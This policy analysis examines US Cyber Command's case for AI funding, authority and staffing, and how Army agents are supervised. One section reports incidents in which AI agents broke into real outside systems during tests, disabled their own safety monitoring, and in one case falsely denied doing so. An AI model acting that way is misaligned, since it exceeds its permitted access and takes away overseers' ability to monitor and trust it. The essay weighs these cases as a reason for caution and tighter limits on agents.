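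King overstated the lack of a US response when he said that nothing had happened to the attackers after Salt Typhoon or the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures. The Treasury Department sanctioned a Chinese company over Salt Typhoon in January 2025, and President Obama imposed sanctions on North Korea after the Sony attack. Still, the intrusions continued, which is what mattered to King's argument.

Hartman replied that China and others will always conduct some activity in cyberspace, and that the command should concentrate on deterring operations that would seriously harm national security. He also saw an advantage in being able to observe Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon and work with industry to build defenses against them. This is a fair answer for espionage, since threats rarely persuade governments to stop spying. Good detection can also discourage an attack by making it more likely to fail. If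 Volt Typhoon's access is meant for use in a war, finding and removing it takes away an option China spent years preparing.

It is a weaker answer to King's point about what adversaries know. Hartman offered to say more in a closed session and put his written answers on offensive action against China in the annex. The government could deliver a threat privately, but Hartman did not say that it had. AI detection can make intrusions harder, but the pilots could not have tested whether it makes them hard enough to change China's behavior.

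### Agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent can act on an alarm by isolating a machine or changing a setting, whereas a tool that only raises alarms leaves the decision to a person. Several incidents disclosed in 2026 give reasons to be careful about letting agents do this.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they did. The next month the ABC News article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* described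 two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

The second kind of failure is especially worrying in network defense, which depends on monitoring. An agent that turns off a noisy sensor to finish a task could open a gap for an intruder.

The military's main reply is that people stay in control. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that all of its AI agents' work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop". According to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026), staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may later do alone. In April 2026, the NSA also joined Australian and other agencies in publishing the guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI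 Services*.

Approving one task at a time is a sensible way to start, but it will get harder as the agents speed up. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months, and that the teams of agents checked in with the human team daily. At that rate, an agent does about three months of an officer's work between check-ins. Nobody can review all of that in detail, so the people in charge would have to sample it or rely on other software to check it.

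Limiting what an agent can do seems a more dependable safeguard than watching everything it does. An agent that hunts for intruders mostly needs to read records. It doesn't need the power to change them, switch off sensors or reach outside the network. Commanders may eventually want agents that can respond within seconds, because an intruder using AI could move that fast. Those agents would need wider powers, which would make false alarms more serious, since each one could take a working system offline before anyone had checked the alarm.

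## The argument for money, authority and skilled people

Cyber Command's leaders have presented AI to Congress partly as a reason to give the command more money, more authority and better people. Neither Haugh nor Hartman set this out as a formal argument, but their statements contain four premises:

1. As AI spreads, advantage goes to the side that gathers data and builds and updates models best and fastest. Haugh wrote this in April 2024, and Hartman repeated it in April 2025.
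2. The United States cannot match China's numbers in cyberspace, so it has to win on quality. This premise is Hartman's. Haugh had called China's cyber workforce the world's largest, but he did not draw that conclusion in his statement.
3. Fast adoption requires control over budgets and buying. Both men made this case.
4. It also requires specialists, whom the military struggles to hire and keep. Both stressed hiring, and Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's top cyber policy official, described the difficulty most plainly in April 2026.

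The first two premises could be true without the third. Even if the faster side wins, the armed services might be able to provide that speed without giving money to Cyber Command. So the claims about budgets and hiring need separate evidence.

### Speed with data and models

Hartman's version of the first premise follows Haugh's almost clause by clause, and Rudd used it a third time in 2026.

| Part of the passage | Haugh, April 2024 | Hartman, April 2025 | Rudd, April 2026 |
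|---|---|---|---|
| When advantage comes | "will accrue" | "accrues" | "accrues" |
| What the winning side sustains | "superiority" | "speed and efficiency" | "speed and efficiency" |
| Work on models | "building" | "building and employing" | "building and employing" |
| Protection of the command's own systems | "deep resilience" | "sufficient resilience" | "sufficient resilience" |

Hartman's biggest change was to replace "superiority" with "speed and efficiency". This set a lower bar, because both sides can be fast but only one can be superior. His addition of "employing" suits a command that relies heavily on models built by private companies. These changes may only reflect an editor's preferences. But the repetition shows that the premise had become the command's standard position, so it should not count as three separate judgments.

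None of the three commanders offered evidence for the premise. Some evidence came from a Senate cybersecurity subcommittee hearing on 25 March 2025, the same day Haugh appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee. The transcript, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025), lists three witnesses: Jim Mitre of RAND, a policy research organization; Dan Tadross of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems and builds them; and David Ferris of Cohere, which develops language models. Cyber Command experts, whom Senator Rounds did not name, had briefed the senators in a closed session beforehand.

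Mitre said the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. That supports the premise on deploying and updating models. The premise looks weaker on building them, because private companies now build the strongest models and adversaries can often use the same ones, as the Chinese group that used Claude did. But a military can keep the data from its own networks and operations to itself.

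Tadross argued that the Defense Department wastes much of that data. After an exercise, he said, it purges or stores the hard drives holding the staff's messages instead of using them to train and test AI. He also said that China had taken the lead in data, caught up in algorithms and remained behind in computing power. He said China had spent at least $1.2 billion in a year on labeling data, or marking up examples so that a model can learn from them, while the United States had spent less than $100 million. Scale AI sells this service, and Tadross gave no source for the figures in his spoken testimony. His complaint about discarded data is plausible, but the spending figures need confirmation from a source with less to gain from them.

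### Quality against numbers

Hartman's second premise was that the United States could not "unilaterally" match the resources China devotes to cyber operations, but that together with allies and industry it could exceed China in the quality of its people and capabilities. He gave no figures for either country's workforce. In his 2026 statement, Rudd called China's cyber force "substantial" and dropped the claim that it was the world's largest, without explaining the change.

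Better people can make up for smaller numbers in some kinds of work. One skilled developer may produce a tool that a hundred average ones could not. But defending a large network also takes numbers, because somebody has to watch all of it and even an excellent team can cover only so much. Rudd conceded part of this in 2026, when he repeated the aim of beating quantity with quality but also wrote that the current forces were "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment".

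AI could weaken the premise in another way. Mitre asked senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. If AI came close to that, a country's capacity in cyberspace would depend less on how many people it employed and more on its computing power, where Tadross thought the United States was still ahead. The United States could then compete on quantity too. But China would also gain, so AI does not automatically favor the side with fewer people.

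### Control over budgets and buying

Cyber Command's main financial power is Enhanced Budget Control, which Congress granted in stages from 2018. The military services supply most of the command's people and equipment and have their own priorities. Enhanced Budget Control lets the command decide what its cyber forces need, plan their spending over several years, draft the yearly request and direct how the money Congress provides is spent.

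| Money | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced Budget Control | More than $2 billion | Haugh, April 2024 |
| Enhanced Budget Control | Nearly $3 billion | Hartman, April 2025 |
| Enhanced Budget Control | Nearly $4 billion | Rudd, April 2026 |
| "AI for Cyber Operations", fiscal 2026 | $5 million requested | Budget documents |
| "AI for Cyber Operations", fiscal 2027 | $138 million requested | Budget documents |
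| "AI for Cyber Operations", fiscal 2028 to 2030 | $124 million, $50 million and $47 million planned | Budget documents |

Haugh called the authority "transformational" and said it was already producing benefits. He also wrote that the command "now has ample authorities" to plan and control its budgets. By 2024, the case was mostly for using and funding powers the command already had. Hartman made a similar point a year later, when he told senators that the new authorities were working. Neither reported how long a tool took to reach operators before and after the change, the comparison that would best test the premise.

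Very little of this money was labeled as AI spending at first. Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command proposes $5M AI Initiative for 2026 budget* compared the first request with a research and development budget of $1.3 billion, of which it was about 0.4%. The AI task force's pilots were already under way, so the command must have been paying for some AI work from other funds. The jump to $138 million therefore overstates how fast its total AI spending grew. In 2026, Rudd thanked Congress for a "significant and strategic investment" in the command's AI but did not give the amount.

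According to Breaking Defense, the larger request would pay for faster analysis of malware from hunt forward missions, automated planning for offensive operations, and access to large language models at several levels of classification. It would also pay for building AI into the training of cyber forces. The budget documents promise "measurable" improvements in these areas.

The planned drop in spending after 2028 is hard to reconcile with the first premise. If advantage depends on constantly updating models, spending should not fall by about two-thirds between fiscal 2027 and 2030. The command may expect high setup costs or intend to move the running costs into other budgets, and forecasts for later years often change. Still, Tadross had warned the senators about this kind of problem, saying that AI is software but the military has to maintain it like hardware.

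### The trouble with buying

Control of the money does not help much if buying remains slow. In 2024 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, briefed Congress on the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the set of linked systems that Cyber Command uses for its missions. According to Rounds, the board was concerned that bureaucracy and long purchasing timelines kept new technology out of the architecture until that technology was nearly obsolete.

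Hartman replied that the command was fielding "relevant, agile, and not obsolete capabilities". It planned to move six programs developed by the services into a single office of its own. But in written answers to Senator Cotton, included in the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript of the April hearing, he called the defense purchasing process a challenge and said that startups' rapid development cycles often conflicted with the government's "deliberate pace".

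The command's own statements suggest that reform was also slow. In 2024 Haugh wrote that the Pentagon was working to give the command "milestone decision authority" over the architecture, meaning the power to approve a program's move from one stage to the next. Over the next two years, Hartman and Rudd each described the transfer as unfinished. Sutton also wrote in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* (2026) that the department's systems for buying and developing technology were too slow.

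The company witnesses at the March 2025 hearing proposed several remedies, most of which would also help their companies. Tadross wanted a shared data system across the department, easier multiyear budgeting, and a goal of using AI agents widely within five years. Scale AI was already building such agents for two regional commands. Ferris wanted easier entry for startups, common standards to prevent dependence on one supplier, and smaller models suited to particular missions. Cohere sells models that customers can run on their own systems, some on as few as two specialized chips.

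The advice could be sound despite the commercial interest behind it. Cyber Command later chose to build infrastructure that lets operators switch between suppliers' models, which is close to what Ferris recommended. Both company witnesses also advised the military to design its own tests, because models can score well on public tests without performing well in real work. Military tests could expose weak products, including the witnesses' own, although Scale AI also builds such tests.

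Ferris said contracting officers could buy something without a competition if it cost less than $250,000, and he suggested a higher limit for urgent AI needs. Junior officials could then get tools much faster, but they would lose a comparison between suppliers, which is especially useful in a market where buyers find quality hard to judge. The proposal would be safer if the military already had the tests that Ferris wanted.

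Mitre had no AI product to sell, though RAND does much of its research for the government. His advice was less about purchasing. He wanted officials to understand what current models can do, give operators enough computing power to experiment, and prepare for surprises, including losing control of an AI system. He added that the Pentagon and industry had no structured forum for exchanging this kind of information.

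### Hiring, the freeze and the reduction

The evidence for a staffing problem is strong. Hartman told senators in April 2025 that Cyber Command had filled only a little over 50% of its civilian posts. He said most of the posts were less than about 18 months old, so the shortfall reflected rapid growth as well as trouble recruiting.

Hiring had become faster but was still slow for people whom private companies also wanted. Haugh reported in 2024 that the command had cut security and personnel processing times by 25% and was working to fill more than 250 vacancies. A year later, Hartman said that a special personnel system for civilian cyber staff had cut hiring time by 45%, from more than a year to less than six months. Those figures don't quite match, since a drop from more than a year to less than six months is over 50%.

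A government-wide hiring freeze then delayed new recruits, as Hartman told Senator Rosen on 9 April. But he added that the command had "not been impacted by any cuts" because the department had exempted it. Roll Call reported that he told the House subcommittee on 16 May that the command was reducing its workforce by 5% to 8%.

Both of Hartman's statements could have been accurate when he made them. In April he was describing cuts that had already happened, and in May a reduction in progress. The exemption may have ended in the five weeks between them, or staff may have been leaving voluntarily, which he might not have counted as cuts. His remark that junior employees would replace departing workers fits either explanation. He is not known to have publicly reconciled the two statements.

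The reduction could have undone some of the command's progress in filling civilian posts. If 52 of every 100 posts had been filled and the reduction fell evenly on those staff, the command would have lost three or four of the 52 and dropped back below half. The work was also growing. Hartman said successful cyber operations had risen by about 25% from 2023 to 2024, and he conceded that managing with fewer people would be "difficult".

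Administration policy caused this part of the shortage, and more money for AI would not have fixed it. An exemption from the freeze would have been cheaper and quicker.

### What became of CYBERCOM 2.0

Haugh's answer to the longer-term problem was CYBERCOM 2.0. In April 2024 he described it as a set of options for the Secretary of Defense. By the next April it had become a plan of about 80 pages with three aims:

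- **Talent management:** choosing suitable people, and keeping them in cyber work long enough to become experts.
- **Advanced training:** taking people who had basic training from the services and making them masters of subjects such as AI, data science and cloud computing.
- **Faster innovation:** getting new tools to the force at the speed and scale it needs.

Hartman said that the Biden administration's defense secretary had approved the recommendations. Hegseth then cut the time for planning how to implement them from six months to 45 days. But The Record's *Don't call it Cyber Command 2.0* reported that Pentagon leaders sent the plan back for reexamination, and described the version released in November 2025 as what was left of the original effort. Breaking Defense (2025) called that release "light on details".

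The revised plan created three new organizations, one each for talent management, advanced training and innovation. Senate Armed Services Committee slides divide the work into 26 lines of effort and 97 tasks. In April 2026 Rudd wrote that the three organizations were still "under construction". AFCEA's *Increasing Lethality Through Cyber Command 2.0* reports that Novotny, who was also leading the department's work on building cyber forces, told a conference that year, "We need people to be in that structure".

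In August 2026 Hegseth gave the plan his full support in a video. He said he had directed the transformation "last fall" (*Hegseth's Cybercom 2.0*, 2026). That is true of the revised version, but Haugh had started the work at least 18 months before then.

Many troops noticed the changes to pay first. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced a scheme to reward progress through basic, senior and master levels in five cyber jobs. The scheme was also going to replace the services' older bonuses, a change that would have cost some troops between $100 and $1,000 a month. Lawrence (2026), in *The Pentagon's new cyber mastery incentive model promised a 'new era.'*, found some services struggling to explain their own plans when the scheme launched on 1 October.

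*Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP 'transition plan'* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the Pentagon then allowed a one-year transition, in which troops in the five jobs could receive the old or new rate, whichever was higher, until 30 September 2027. The Pentagon said that more than 21% of the Cyber Mission Force had earned higher qualifications since June. This is promising, but some of those people may already have had the skills and only obtained the certificate. The figure also does not show whether more of them will stay.

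The five jobs are cyberspace operator, exploitation analyst, capabilities developer, host analyst and network analyst. None is specifically in AI or data science, though some developers will work on AI and the Pentagon may add other jobs later. For now, the new pay does little directly for the AI specialists Hartman said the command needed.

### A separate cyber service

Critics of CYBERCOM 2.0 argue that it leaves the main problem in place. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps would still recruit cyber troops and manage their careers, and each has other priorities. A separate Cyber Force could set one career path and one pay scale. Lonergan and Montgomery (2026), in *The US military is not organized for cyber war*, argue that creating a Cyber Force would not be a judgment on Cyber Command's performance. A command can use its forces well and still get too few people from the services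 that supply them.

The usual objections to a separate Cyber Force are cost and disruption. Two Washington research organizations examined a plan for one, and Stassis (2026), in *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*, reported that setting it up would take at least a year. The added cost might be less than $10 billion, since the services may already spend some of that money. A new service would also compete with the same private employers for skilled people, and creating it might distract the force while AI is changing rapidly.

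A new cyber service has serious support in Congress. In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed an amendment to create one under the Army, and it failed narrowly (Novelly, 2026, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*). Two months earlier, Sutton had left room for a change of structure, writing that the principles of CYBERCOM 2.0 would hold whichever "organizational model ultimately emerges".

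The trouble over pay somewhat strengthens the case for a new service, because it shows how hard it is to impose one system on several services with different bonuses. But a new service would also have to merge those bonuses, along with ranks, bases and promotion rules. CYBERCOM 2.0 is cheaper to try, and its backers can fairly ask for time to see whether it keeps more experts in uniform.

### Can AI close the skills gap?

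Cotton asked Hartman whether AI tools could help make up for the shortage of skilled people, and Hartman answered in writing that they were "essential" to doing so. But the copilots and agentic assistants he had in mind were still only planned for fiscal 2026, so they could not have helped the junior staff replacing experienced colleagues that spring.

Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026, and the clearest public progress has come from Army Cyber Command. Its AI agents began in a closed test environment and now work in the Army's part of the Defense Department network. People check and retrain the agents between tasks. DefenseScoop reported in October 2026 that the command treats each agent as a "basic" operator with limited permissions, and that Eubank said none had "strayed" so far. The team has also shared tools with the command that defends the wider network.

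The Army's more ambitious Project Griffin would use agents to read data from its network sensors and take defensive action automatically. By mid-October the Army had narrowed more than 100 industry proposals to two and was about to announce the awards, so the project was not yet a working defense. An Army official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) worried that vulnerable agents would give adversaries something new to attack.

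It is less clear whether Cyber Command as a whole met Hartman's schedule. Rudd's April 2026 statement described pilot programs but did not mention copilots. The fiscal 2027 request for money to provide language models at several classification levels suggests that many operators still lacked access. The command has not published how many people use copilots or how much more work they get done with them.

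Hartman and Sutton also expected AI to help in different ways. Hartman expected it to let less experienced people contribute sooner and take on more valuable tasks. Sutton expected it to automate lower-risk work so that people could concentrate on specialized skills. Hartman's version reduces the need for experts, at least in the short term, while Sutton's makes them more important.

The Army's experience so far fits Sutton's version better, because its agents depend on people who can recognize a bad result. The agents also create a problem for training. The Army is building them for exploitation analysis and network analysis, two of the five jobs in the Pentagon's new pay scheme. Beginners usually learn these jobs by doing the simpler parts, which are also the easiest to give to an agent.

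By November 2026 the Pentagon was treating AI as a "fundamental requirement" in training its cybersecurity staff, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). This should help staff use the new tools, but they will also need practice doing the work without them. Otherwise, in a few years the services may have too few people able to check their many AI agents.
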